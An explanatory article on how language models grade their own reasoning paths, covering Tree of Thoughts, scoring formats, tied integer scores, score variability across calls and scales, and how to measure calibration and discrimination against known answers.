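# How language models score their own reasoning paths: whether integer scores track correctness, and what happens when all scores must differ

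## How a model is asked to score its own reasoning paths

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and it normally picks each token partly at random. So a model that gets the same maths problem five times will often write five different solutions, some right and some wrong. Developers use this variation by having the model write several attempts, then calling it again with those attempts and an instruction to grade them. The grade is usually a whole number, say from 1 to 10, and the surrounding program uses it to decide which attempt to keep.

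A reasoning path is an attempt at a problem written out step by step. It may be complete, ending in a final answer, or partial, containing only the first steps. The evaluator is the model that grades the paths. In self-scoring, the evaluator is the same model that wrote them. Self-scoring is easy to set up because it needs no answer key or separately trained grading model. However, a model that makes a mistake while writing a path may overlook it while grading.

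### Writing, scoring, acting

The program collects several paths from the model, gets a score for each, and acts on the scores. It may return the best path as the answer, or send a promising partial path back to the model and start another round. *TREETHINK* (Akbudak, Ulusan and colleagues, 2026), a software library for searching through mathematical proofs, divides this loop into four stages: select a partial path, expand it with new steps, evaluate those steps, and verify the result with an outside proof checker. Most problems have no such checker, so the program has to rely on the evaluator's score alone.

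A small made-up case makes the rest easier to follow. A model writes five paths, A to E, for one problem. The evaluator sees one path at a time and gives these scores:

| Path | Final answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 9 |
| B | correct | 9 |
| C | correct | 8 |
| D | wrong | 9 |
| E | wrong | 7 |

Two paths for the same problem tie when they receive the same score, and a tie for the highest score is a top tie. Here, paths A, B and D are in the top tie.

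Programs use such scores in five ways. The simplest is best-of-N selection, which means generating N paths and keeping the one with the highest score. In the example, three paths tie for the highest score, and a random pick among them succeeds two times in three, slightly better than the three times in five for a random pick among all five paths. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) also found a small gain on GAIA, a benchmark of research-style questions for AI agents. At each step, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 proposed several next actions, and another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, scored them. Going from one candidate action to four raised accuracy from 53.33% to 53.94%, or one more correct answer in 165, and raised token use by a third.

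A program that branches at every step can't continue every branch, so it also uses scores to prune the search. In TREETHINK, beam search keeps the k best partial paths at each depth and discards the others, while best-first search keeps every path but always continues the one with the highest score. Imprecise scores do less harm in pruning than in picking a single path, because the program can keep several paths. If A to E were partial paths and the program kept two of them, any two from the top tie would include A or B.

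The program can also write paths one by one and stop at the first that scores high enough, so it doesn't have to write the rest. If the five paths arrive in random order and the threshold is 9, A, B and D are equally likely to qualify first, and the answer is right two times in three. With a threshold of 8, C also qualifies and the chance rises to three in four. The lower threshold gives a better result here, which is a reason to doubt the scores of 9.

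A fourth use is to weight votes. Many systems return the final answer that the most paths reach, a method called self-consistency, and scores can weight each path's vote. In the example, the correct answer collects 9 + 9 + 8 = 26 points, while a wrong answer collects only 16 even if D and E agree on it. The vote therefore picks the correct answer without breaking the tie for the top score. This method only works where a program can tell that two answers are the same, and it helps little when most of the paths share a mistake.

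Finally, developers can use scores to select training data. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes how developers run a search, collect the good paths it finds, and train the model on them. It stresses that a score used in search affects only the problem being solved, whereas a score used in training has a lasting effect on the model. If a developer kept every path that scored 9 in the example, a third of the training data would be wrong.

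### Tree of Thoughts

Much of this follows *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which started from the observation that a model writing from left to right cannot take back an early mistake. One of its test problems was the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers by ordinary arithmetic to make 24. About 60% of GPT-4's step-by-step attempts had already failed after the first step, or roughly three words.

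To fix this, they treated the problem as a tree. Each node is a partial path, each branch is a possible next step (a "thought"), and the program chooses at every level which nodes to explore further. Older search programs made this choice with evaluation rules that people had programmed, as in the chess computer Deep Blue, or that a network had learned, as in the Go program AlphaGo. Yao and colleagues instead used the language model itself to evaluate the nodes, and described two ways to prompt it.

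The first is the value prompt, which asks the model to judge one partial path per call. *Understanding and Implementing the Tree of Thoughts Paradigm* (2025), a tutorial on the Hugging Face website, reproduces the Game of 24 version from the original code. The prompt opens with "Evaluate if given numbers can reach 24 (sure/likely/impossible)", followed by eight worked examples and then the numbers that remain on the path. In one example, the numbers are 10 and 14, and the verdict is "sure" because 10 + 14 = 24. In another, the numbers are 1, 3 and 3, two combinations fall well short of 24, and the verdict is "impossible" because the numbers are all too small.

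Two examples end in the middle verdict, "likely", after a couple of failed combinations and a remark that the numbers are "within a reasonable range". One has the numbers 5, 7 and 8, which cannot make 24, and the other has 5, 6 and 6, which can (5 × 6 − 6 = 24). So "likely" means something like "a few quick tries did not settle it", and the evaluator learns from the examples to stop looking at that point. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that the values only had to be roughly helpful for choosing where to search.

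The program then counts each "impossible" as 0.001, each "likely" as 1 and each "sure" as 20. It asks for the verdict three times and adds up the results, so the maximum is 60. The tutorial calls these weights "ad hoc", and they let a single "sure" outweigh three "likely" verdicts, even if the other two verdicts are "impossible" (20.002 against 3). Only ten different totals are possible, so ties are bound to occur. The search keeps the five candidates with the highest totals at each step. The sorting function in the tutorial's code leaves tied candidates in their existing order, so if they compete for the last place, the one the model wrote first gets it.

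The vote prompt shows the evaluator all the candidates together. Yao and colleagues used it for tasks such as planning a short piece of prose, where a plan is hard to judge on its own. In the general-purpose version, the instruction is to decide which choice is most promising, to "Analyze each choice in detail", and to finish with the words "The best choice is" and the number of that choice. That number only identifies the choice. The program runs the prompt five times, and a candidate's score is the number of votes it gets. For the prose task, the model wrote five plans and the program used five votes to select one. The model then wrote five passages from that plan, and the program held another vote. Ties can happen here as well, for example when the votes split two, two and one.

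On 100 of the harder Game of 24 puzzles, the tree search with the value prompt solved 74%, while GPT-4 with ordinary step-by-step reasoning solved 4%. Ordinary reasoning would have reached 49% if a puzzle counted as solved when any of 100 attempts was correct. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the differences between methods are more interesting than the absolute scores.

Yao and colleagues also tested the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4. Success fell from 74% to 64% when GPT-3.5 was only the evaluator, to 31% when it was only the writer, and to 19% when it was both. A better evaluator helped, but a better writer helped far more. The subtitle of a follow-up paper, *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024), is "Larger Models Excel in Generation, Not Discrimination", which is consistent with this result.

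In a third task, small crosswords, the program abandoned a branch whenever the evaluator judged one of the remaining clues impossible to fill. Some of those judgments were wrong because the puzzles contained rare words; GPT-4 treated "agend", an old form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the search reached the correct solution in four of 20 games, including three that the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps. But the share of correct words dropped from 60% to 41.5% without pruning, so the evaluator was still useful despite its mistakes.

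### How many paths the evaluator sees

Anyone who builds a scoring step today faces the same choices as Yao and colleagues, starting with how many paths to show the evaluator at once. In pointwise scoring, the evaluator scores each path in a separate call, without seeing the others. The value prompt works this way. The calls can run in parallel, the order of the paths cannot affect the scores, and a later path can be scored without rescoring the earlier ones. But nothing holds the separate calls to a common standard, so the 9 for A and the 9 for D in the example may reflect quite different assessments.

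Joint scoring evaluates several paths in one call and gives each a score. *Agent Alpha* (Tang, Chen and Lan, 2026) uses it in a system that operates a computer by mouse and keyboard. At each point the model proposes up to five next actions, and the system tries them out. The evaluator then receives all of these actions at once, with a screenshot of each outcome and short notes on what changed, and returns a list of scores between −1 and 1. Tang and colleagues argue that separate calls lack a consistent frame of reference, which hurts most when the candidates are nearly alike.

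On OSWorld, a benchmark of about 360 desktop tasks, the system solved 64.27% with joint scoring and 57.96% with independent scoring, a difference of about 23 tasks. This is decent evidence for joint scoring, but the joint prompt also discourages identical scores, so part of the gain may come from that instruction rather than from seeing the paths side by side. Joint scoring also has drawbacks. The prompt grows with every path, each path's score depends on the other paths in the prompt, and the model may favor a path because of its place in the prompt, which is called position bias.

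In pairwise comparison, the evaluator picks the better of two paths instead of rating each on a scale, with or without the option of a tie. Comparing every pair takes many comparisons, with ten needed for just five paths. Akbudak and colleagues instead use a knockout tournament, in which each comparison eliminates one candidate, so eight candidates need seven comparisons. The program then converts the round each candidate reached into a score between 0 and 1. This produces one clear winner, but the four candidates eliminated in the first round get the same score, however different they are. That hardly matters for best-of-N selection, but it might for a search that keeps the best four.

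Other designs fall in between. *SELT* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the answers found so far into at most five groups of similar answers and takes the highest-scoring answer from each. The evaluator still scores one path at a time, but it has these representatives as a reference.

### Partial or complete paths

Scoring a partial path, unlike scoring a complete one, requires a forecast. It isn't always clear whether the score estimates the chance that some good continuation exists or the chance that this particular model will find one, and the two can differ widely on a hard problem. The Game of 24 code uses separate prompts for partial and complete paths. Once a path contains a final answer, the evaluator may reply only "sure" or "impossible", not "likely" as it could before.

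Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch2Skill*, have the model score partial paths by whether the steps so far are likely to support a correct completion. What is distinctive is what happens to this progress score afterwards. The program passes it up the tree, so that every earlier step on the path keeps a running average of the scores given to it and to the steps that grew out of it. Suppose a first step scores 0.6 and its three continuations score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The first step's average is then 0.45. When the program decides where to search next, it computes for each child v of a node u

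Q(v) + c · P(v | u) · √max(1, N(u)) / (1 + N(v))

and takes the largest. Q is the running average and N counts visits. P is a starting weight, equal for all siblings when the model's own probabilities are not available, and c sets the taste for exploration. The second term shrinks as visits to v pile up, so a step with a middling score still gets its turn if the program has neglected it.

The search serves an unusual form of the fifth use of a score. When the search on a training problem ends, a second model compares the steps of one good path with their sibling steps and revises a written set of instructions, a "skill", that the first model will read on future problems. The first model's parameters don't change. Average results over six benchmarks and five models rose from 50.8 without a skill to 69.1 with one. This gain is weak evidence about the accuracy of the progress scores, because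 the training problems have known outcomes and Ren and colleagues choose the good path by outcome first. The model's scores guide the search and help to distinguish between paths that ended the same way.

Agent Alpha passes the maximum score up the tree instead of the average, so the first step in the example above would score 0.9 rather than 0.45. The reasoning is that a computer task needs only one working sequence of actions, so bad siblings should not count against a good one. When Tang and colleagues switched from the maximum to the average, success on OSWorld fell from 64.27% to 45.42%. That drop is three times the loss from giving up joint scoring, so how a program combines scores can matter more than how it collects them.

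### The scale

In Tree of Thoughts, Yao and colleagues used three verdicts for one task and mentioned a number from 1 to 10 as an alternative. The options have changed little since. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the three verdicts or a value between 0 and 1 as the standard options. The scoring tool in TREETHINK uses a fixed scale, such as 0 to 20, and the program then rescales the score to between 0 and 1.

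Rescaling scores doesn't change their ranking, and the format of a score can make a scale look finer than it is. Agent Alpha's scale runs from −1 to 1, but the sample output in its prompt has one decimal place. An evaluator that follows the sample has 21 values to choose from, the same number as on an integer scale from 0 to 20. It is also likely to use some of the available values far more than others.

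Defining what each score means probably deserves more thought than choosing how many scores to allow. In Agent Alpha's prompt, 1.0 means that the actions complete the task or nearly do, 0.5 to 0.9 means significant progress, and scores below −0.5 are for harmful or completely wrong actions. An evaluator without such descriptions has to apply its own standard for separating a 7 from an 8, and that standard may change from one call to the next.

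### Reasoning before the score

A model can print only a number, or it can first write an assessment and then the number. Written reasoning can influence the score only if it comes before the score, because a model produces each token from the text before it.

*MASTER* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes the written check a separate stage. Its system answers questions by taking steps such as a web search. After each step, GPT-4 writes a validation that reviews the key facts in the path so far. It then writes an assessment that ends with two numbers, a score for the path and its confidence in that score. In tests on 100 questions from each of three benchmarks, removing the validation lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 62.3% on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, and from 80.0% to 56.3% on WebShop, a simulated online store. The drop was smaller on the programming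 benchmark MBPP, from 91.0% to 86.3%. There the system runs the code on test cases, so the evaluator already has direct evidence of whether the code works.

The confidence determines how much the first score counts once later evidence comes in. With confidence c and first score r, both between 0 and 1, the value of a step is

c · r + (1 − c) · (average score of the failed answers that grew out of it)

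If a step has a score of 0.8 and a confidence of 0.7, and its continuations later average 0.2, its score drops to 0.62. With a confidence of 0.3, it would drop to 0.38. A step with low confidence also gets a larger exploration bonus because its value is less certain.

One of the paper's worked examples shows why a correction of this kind is useful. The question was which American comedienne and television host took part in the series *Girls Who Do Comedy*. One partial path followed up Whoopi Goldberg and got a score of 8 with confidence 7. Another ran a broader search and got a score of 6 with confidence 9. The program continued the first path, which led to two answers of "Whoopi Goldberg". Both scored 2 because the validation step found no evidence that she was a television host. The other path led to Joan Rivers, an answer that scored 10 and passed the final yes-or-no check, which ends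 the search. The search recovered from the Goldberg path's higher early score because a failure later in a path could still count against it.

Agent Alpha's evaluator prints only the list of scores, but a separate call has already written notes on what each action changed. Both systems therefore describe the evidence before grading it.

### One call or several

The last choice is how many times to ask for each score. Scores vary from call to call for the same reason that reasoning paths do. When Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 grade finished passages from 1 to 10, they asked five times per passage and found a standard deviation of about 0.56, so a half-point gap between two single scores means very little. Averaging five independent scores would cut the standard deviation to about 0.25. The average can also fall between integers, which breaks some ties. Scoring five paths three times each takes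 15 calls under pointwise scoring, or three longer calls under joint scoring.

MASTER instead sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 0 for the validation and the assessment, so a second call would mostly repeat the first. This stability doesn't show that the result is accurate, because the model could make the same mistake about a path on every call.

Wu and colleagues calculate a step's value from both its scores and how many it has, which limits the effect of a single high score. If a step has n scores that add up to S, and the average score over the whole tree is m, its value is (2m + S) / (2 + n). With a tree average of 6, a single 9 gives a value of 7, while five 9s give about 8.1.

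### Calibration, discrimination and ties

The scores from any of these designs can be judged on two separate qualities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely a score, read as a probability, matches the share of paths with that score that are correct. Discrimination is how reliably correct paths score higher than incorrect ones for the same problem.

A score can be well calibrated without separating correct paths from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If an evaluator gives all five paths in the example a 6 out of 10, it is perfectly calibrated on this problem, because three of the five are correct, but its scores are useless for choosing between them. Suppose another evaluator always gives correct paths a 3 and wrong paths a 2. Its scores are badly off as probabilities, since paths with a 3 are always right, but best-of-N selection using them would always pick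 a correct path when there is one.

Picking a path or pruning a search only requires the scores to put paths in the right order. Stopping at a threshold or admitting paths into a training set by score requires a 9 to mean roughly the same thing on every problem, which is closer to calibration.

Ties are a third, separate issue. An evaluator that gives five different scores at random never produces a tie, but its scores don't discriminate between correct and incorrect paths. The evaluator that gives only 3s and 2s produces ties on every problem, but they are harmless because every path in the top tie is correct. In the running example, the tie between A and B is also harmless, since either path will do. The tie between A and D does harm, but it cannot be distinguished from the harmless one using only the three 9s.

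## Which integers evaluators give, and how often they tie

How often an evaluator produces harmful ties like the one between paths A and D depends on which integers it gives. Evaluators usually use only a small part of the printed scale.

Most of the evidence comes from evaluators that scored text written by other models, often answers to everyday requests rather than reasoning paths. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the exception, because GPT-5-mini both wrote and scored the answers in its main experiments. How often a model gives round numbers probably doesn't depend on who wrote the text, but how high its scores are might.

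### The numbers on a 0–100 scale

The most direct test of scoring formats is by Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*. They took 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection in which several models answer the same request, so each prompt had just under four responses. Three evaluators (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) scored all of them in five formats:

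- a verdict of accept or reject
- a rating from 1 to 5
- a score from 0 to 100
- an anchored comparison, in which the evaluator compares each response with one fixed response to the same prompt and picks one of five verdicts, from much better to much worse
- a tournament, in which the evaluator compares every pair of responses to a prompt, and a response's score is its average result

The evaluators wrote no reasoning before the verdict and always gave their most probable answer.

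On the 0–100 scale, each evaluator used only 33 to 37 of the 101 available values. Multiples of five made up 74.7% of Nemotron's scores, 95.9% of Qwen's and 99.6% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek gave 70.2% of the responses a score of 85, 75, 45 or 65. Nemotron gave the most scores that weren't multiples of five, but its scores agreed least with GPT-4's reference scores for the same responses, so a score of 83 isn't a sign of a more careful evaluation than a score of 85.

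Even the count of 37 values overstates how finely DeepSeek scores, because a score it gave twice counts as much as one it gave 3,791 times. The count also depends on how much text the evaluator scores. Random samples of a third of the responses contained only about 28 different values, although DeepSeek's way of scoring was the same.

### The effective number of levels

A better measure starts from ties. Suppose an evaluator gives score i to a share pᵢ of all paths. Two paths picked at random both get score i with probability pᵢ × pᵢ, so the probability that they get the same score, whichever it is, is

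tie probability = p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K²

If the evaluator used K scores equally often, each score's share would be 1/K and the tie probability would be K × (1/K)² = 1/K. One divided by the tie probability therefore gives the effective number of levels, which is the number of equally used scores that would produce the same rate of ties.

An evaluator that scores paths from 1 to 10 might give 50% of them a 9, 30% an 8 and 20% a 10. The probability that two randomly drawn paths tie is then 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the effective number of levels is 1 / 0.38, or about 2.6. Among five randomly drawn paths, two or more share the top score 57% of the time.

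The results for the five formats are below. Each range covers the three evaluators.

| Format | Available values | Tie probability | Effective levels | Prompts with a top tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 2 | 50–58% | 1.7–2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 5 | 24–30% | 3.3–4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 101 | 10–14% | 7.0–9.9 | 40–47% |
| Anchored comparison | 5 | 26–37% | 2.7–3.9 | 23–67% |
| Tournament | no fixed set | 4–7% | 14–28 | 4–10% |

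The 0–100 scale offers about twenty times as many values as the 1–5 scale, but in practice it provides only two to three times as many levels. A program that picks the highest-scoring response still has to break a tie on more than two in five prompts with 0–100 scores, and on more than three in four with yes-or-no verdicts.

Gondara and colleagues report that the choice of format accounts for 97% of the variation in tie probability across the 15 combinations of format and evaluator, while the choice of evaluator accounts for 0.4%. Part of the format's effect is arithmetic, because with only two verdicts the tie probability is at least 50%. But all three evaluators also filled the scales similarly, using 66% to 100% of the capacity of the two short scales and 7% to 10% of the capacity of the 0–100 scale.

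The tie probability in the table compares responses from the whole collection, most of which answer different prompts. Best-of-N selection only compares paths for the same problem, where ties can be more common. If DeepSeek's scores on the 0–100 scale behaved like seven equally likely levels, the top score among four responses would be tied about 27% of the time. The actual figure was 45%, probably because responses to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality, and because DeepSeek often gives 85 and 75, which are high enough to be the top score for many prompts. Anyone measuring ties in their own system should therefore count tied pairs within each problem, and count ties for the top score separately.

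The tournament almost eliminated ties but didn't improve the scores. When Nemotron ran the tournament, the winner was a top response according to the GPT-4 reference for 38% of prompts, compared with 36% for a random pick. Position bias was at least part of the reason the winner did little better than a random pick.

### Crowding at the top

An evaluator can also fail to distinguish between answers because it gives most of them the same high score. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini answer 2,284 questions from six benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and general requests, then score its own answers from 0 to 5. It gave 78.9% of them a 5. The probability that two randomly chosen answers both got a 5 is therefore 0.789², or 62%, so the scale had at most 1/0.62, or 1.6, effective levels, compared with 2 for an evenly split yes-or-no verdict.

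If about four in five answers deserve full marks, an accurate evaluator should give about that many 5s, so the large share of 5s is not necessarily a fault. GPT-5-mini wrote only one answer per question, so the test didn't measure how often several attempts at the same problem would tie.

*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes it easier to tell whether high scores are deserved. It collected 70 research-level mathematics problems from university mathematicians. Each problem had one solution by its author and nine by language models, selected so that four were correct and five incorrect, which made half of the ten solutions wrong. Four evaluators wrote an analysis of each solution and then scored it from 1 to 10, with 10 reserved for a completely correct and rigorous solution.

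The scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, spread over much of the scale. The scores of the two Qwen models clustered near 10, especially those of the larger one, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Son and colleagues call this a ceiling effect. Half of the solutions were wrong, so many of these high scores must have been undeserved, even though the rubric described what a 10 meant.

So two evaluators can use the same scale very differently. Gondara and colleagues found that the evaluator hardly affects ties because they compared formats with anywhere from two to 101 values, and this range outweighs most differences between evaluators. Once they subtracted the lowest tie probability each format allows, the format explained only 54% of the remaining variation. How a particular evaluator uses a particular scale explained most of the rest. A developer should expect a 1–10 scale to have few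 effective levels, but can't know how few without testing the evaluator.

*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured ties between short research proposals, most of them reconstructed from published or submitted papers. Evaluators limited to whole numbers often gave two proposals the same score in more than 40% to 60% of cases, which is roughly the tie rate expected if they used only two scores equally often. The general-purpose language models had a 1-to-10 scale with a one-line description of every score, so describing the scores did not prevent ties here either.

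The comparison was with reward models, which are networks trained to output a quality score as a decimal number instead of writing it as text. The two that Xin and colleagues trained on 19,670 pairs of proposals gave exactly equal scores in about 1% of cases or fewer, and scores within 0.1 of each other after rescaling in fewer than 8%.

These two models were also the most accurate. When one paper had been accepted at a conference and the other rejected, they picked the accepted one 67% to 68% of the time. Their fine scores alone can't explain this. General-purpose reward models also tie far less often than integer raters, but the ones that score one proposal at a time were right 48% to 52% of the time, no better than chance. The best integer rater, Qwen3.8-27B, reached 62.8% even with every tie counted as half right.

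### How much the same path's score moves

Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4's scores vary between calls, and other models' scores do too. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three other evaluators three times each with the same prompt and settings.

Krippendorff's alpha, used here to measure agreement between runs, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance; 0.8 is a common threshold for good agreement. When the evaluators answered yes or no to whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they had to say which of two conversations was better, or call a tie, the values fell to 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56. Even Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs in only 61.3% of cases.

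Alpha can be low even when scores rarely change. If an evaluator gives nearly everything a 5, chance alone produces high agreement, so a few changes are enough to lower alpha. But 61.3% is a plain count, and it means that a single call would often have led to a different choice.

Turning off random sampling, as MASTER does, didn't make the verdicts more accurate. On the summary task, Qwen3-32B's accuracy (averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries) was 79.4% for a typical single run, 79.2% without random sampling and 80.6% for a majority vote over the three runs. The vote helped Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 a little more, by about two points each.

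Son and colleagues scored each mathematical solution 64 times and compared averages of fewer scores with the full average. With eight scores, the average error was less than 5% of the scale, or half a point out of ten. That is precise enough to separate a 5 from an 8, but not always a 9 from a 9.3.

Changing the scale also changes the scores. Kim and colleagues converted GPT-5-mini's scores on 13 scales to a common range of 0 to 100. On average, 14.2% of the scores on the other scales differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0 to 5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. The average includes some odd scales, such as 0.74 to 1.48, where 24% of scores differed by more than 10 points. On the ordinary scales of 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, about one in ten did. Some of these scores would probably have changed in a second run on the same scale.

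Scores for mathematics were among the steadier ones. On average over the 12 alternative scales, 7.3% of scores on the MATH-500 benchmark moved by more than 10 points, compared with 26% on IFEval, which tests whether an answer follows detailed instructions. The choice of evaluator mattered even more than the subject. Between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A developer who has tuned a threshold on one scale or model therefore needs to recheck it after changing either.

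How the rubric is presented has a smaller effect, at least on rankings. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) kept a five-point scale and changed only the order of its descriptions or its labels. They listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1 or in random order, or replaced the digits with letters or Roman numerals. They then measured how well five evaluators' scores correlated with reference scores.

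On the largest dataset, with 2,780 responses and human reference scores, no change of presentation moved the rank correlation by more than about 0.03. Starting from the top score raised it slightly for all five evaluators. The largest drop was on a set of 320 responses with reference scores from GPT-4.1, where putting the descriptions in random order lowered the correlation for the small model Qwen3-8B from 0.66 to 0.51. On the same set, the correlation for DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.43 to 0.51. Most of the shifts are small and they go in both directions, although Li and colleagues describe the biases as substantial. Individual scores can also change, and new ties can form, without this showing in the correlation.

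Rankings are even more stable when a program averages many calls. Son and colleagues had the two GPT-OSS models score the solutions with three prompts: the researchers' own 1–10 rubric, a 0–7 rubric for grading proofs, and a yes-or-no question about correctness. After they averaged 64 calls per solution, the rank correlations between the prompts were all between 0.91 and 0.96. The choice of prompt strongly affects how high the scores are, but has much less effect on the order of the paths.

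### Why two paths get the same score

Two paths can tie because they are equally good, because the evaluator can't distinguish them, or because it can but the difference disappears when it rounds to an integer. The scores are equal in all three cases, so finding the cause of a tie requires other evidence.

Avoiding a tie can be a mistake, because equally good paths should tie. Under the rubric of Son and colleagues, every completely correct solution should get a 10, so a problem with several correct solutions should produce a tie for the top score. Gondara and colleagues could test exact equality, because the fixed response in their anchored format was also one of the responses to be scored and was therefore compared with itself. Qwen returned a tie in 99.6% of these 4,000 comparisons, DeepSeek in 95.8%, and Nemotron in only 42.3%. In its remaining comparisons, Nemotron reported a difference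 between two identical texts.

It is harder to say how many ordinary ties come from equal quality. In 28% of the UltraFeedback prompts, two or more responses share the highest GPT-4 reference score, but this is an uncertain guide because those scores also come from a model and have the same rounding problem.

Hard problems give the clearest sign that evaluators sometimes can't tell paths apart. Son and colleagues measured difficulty by how often a model solved a problem in 64 attempts, then compared the average scores of correct and wrong solutions. The gap shrank sharply as problems got harder, though it didn't quite disappear on problems the model almost never solved. A finer scale doesn't help when the evaluator can't distinguish a correct path from a wrong one. If the output format produces different scores anyway, the resulting ranking can be no better than chance, as it was for the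 general reward models that compared research proposals.

There is also good evidence that evaluators round their scores. The multiples of five on the 0–100 scale suggest it, and Kim and colleagues found a more striking case with a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, on which GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of its evaluations. A 7.0 rescales to 80 out of 100, whereas the model's most common score on the 0–5 scale was the maximum. The model seems to have chosen 7.0 because it is a round number near the top of the scale. When the prompt told it to give a fully correct answer the maximum score, the share of MATH-500 scores that differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. This suggests that the model had judged the answers much the same on both scales even without that instruction.

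Evaluators also agreed with a GPT-4 reference about the top response more often when they used a finer scale. DeepSeek's top-scored response was one of the GPT-4 reference's top responses in 50.5% of prompts with accept or reject, 58.2% with the 1–5 scale and 60.7% with the 0–100 scale. Qwen's results were nearly the same, and Nemotron improved mainly on the 0–100 scale. The evaluators and responses were the same throughout, so the coarser scales had probably hidden real differences between responses. For DeepSeek and Qwen, most of the gain came from going from two values to five, and the other 96 values added little.

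For the GPT-OSS models, the share of "yes" verdicts over 64 calls ranked the solutions almost as the averaged 1–10 scores did (a correlation of about 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.95 for the larger), even though a single verdict has only two levels. So a model's probability of answering "yes" contains more information than a single verdict, and the probabilities it gives to the possible scores may provide some of this information without repeated calls.

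Scoring tied paths several more times, with some randomness in the sampling, can show whether rounding hid a difference between them. Suppose A, B and D all get a 9, and in ten more calls A and B average 9.2 while D averages 8.6. If a gap like this appears consistently across many problems, rounding had hidden a difference. If the averages stay together, the paths are either equally good or indistinguishable to this evaluator, and only an outside check, such as an answer key, can determine which.

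When candidates remain tied after repeated scoring, the program needs other evidence to choose between them, such as test results for code or a vote among final answers. *Towards Rationale-Answer Alignment of LVLMs via Self-Rationale Calibration* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in models that answer questions about images. Its evaluator compared answers in pairs on a scale from −5 to 5. Answers of similar quality could get neutral scores, so the method combined each answer's rank in these comparisons with its rank by the probability assigned by the model that wrote it. This separates more of the candidates, but a model can give a high probability to a wrong answer.

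## How to test whether the scores track correctness

A developer can't tell from the three 9s in the running example that path D is wrong, so a test has to use problems with known answers. The evaluator scores paths for those problems, and the developer compares the scores with the answer key. This takes little code, but the result depends heavily on which paths the developer compares and how the comparison treats ties, and a careless choice of either can make a nearly useless evaluator look good.

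### The procedure

1. Choose a few hundred problems with known answers, similar in kind and difficulty to those the system will face.
2. Have the model write several paths for each problem, with the same prompt and settings as in the finished system, and mark each path as correct or incorrect.
3. Score every path exactly as the finished system will.
4. Measure calibration over all the paths together.
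5. Measure discrimination separately within each problem that has both correct and incorrect paths, and average the results.
6. Count the tied pairs within each problem, and count top ties separately.
7. Apply the system's real selection rule, and compare its picks with a random pick and with the best possible pick.

A final answer is easy to check, but a path can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so it helps to have a person read a sample of paths. Partial paths have no final answer, so a developer can have the model finish each one many times and use the share of completions that reach the right answer as the reference for its score.

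### Calibration

To test calibration, the developer has to turn the scores into probabilities, for example by dividing them by ten. The five paths then have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, which average 0.84. Three of the five paths are correct, a fraction of 0.60, so the evaluator is overconfident by 0.24 on average.

An average can hide errors that cancel out. The expected calibration error avoids some of this by sorting the paths into groups with similar scores and comparing score with accuracy in each group:

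expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of paths in the group) × |average score − share correct|

With one group per score, the three 9s average 0.9 and two are correct, so the gap is 0.233. The single 8 is correct (a gap of 0.2) and the single 7 is wrong (a gap of 0.7). The error is 3/5 × 0.233 + 1/5 × 0.2 + 1/5 × 0.7 = 0.32.

The result depends on how the scores are grouped. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well models judge answers in different languages, uses 15 groups of equal width, which would also keep 7, 8 and 9 apart. If 7 and 8 shared a group, the evaluator's underconfidence about C would partly cancel its overconfidence about E, and the error would fall to 0.24. Small groups can also inflate the error, because the formula counts gaps that arise by chance. Five paths can illustrate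 the arithmetic, but a real measurement needs far more.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for a correct path and 0 for a wrong one:

(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.9² + 0.7²) / 5 = 1.36 / 5 = 0.272

A lower Brier score is better, and D alone contributes 0.81 of the 1.36 total. The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning an evaluator gets the best expected result only by reporting its true probability.

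Neither calibration error nor the Brier score shows whether the scores can be used to choose between paths. The evaluator that gives every path a 6 provides no basis for choosing, yet it does better than the example's evaluator on both measures, with a calibration error of 0 and a Brier score of 0.24.

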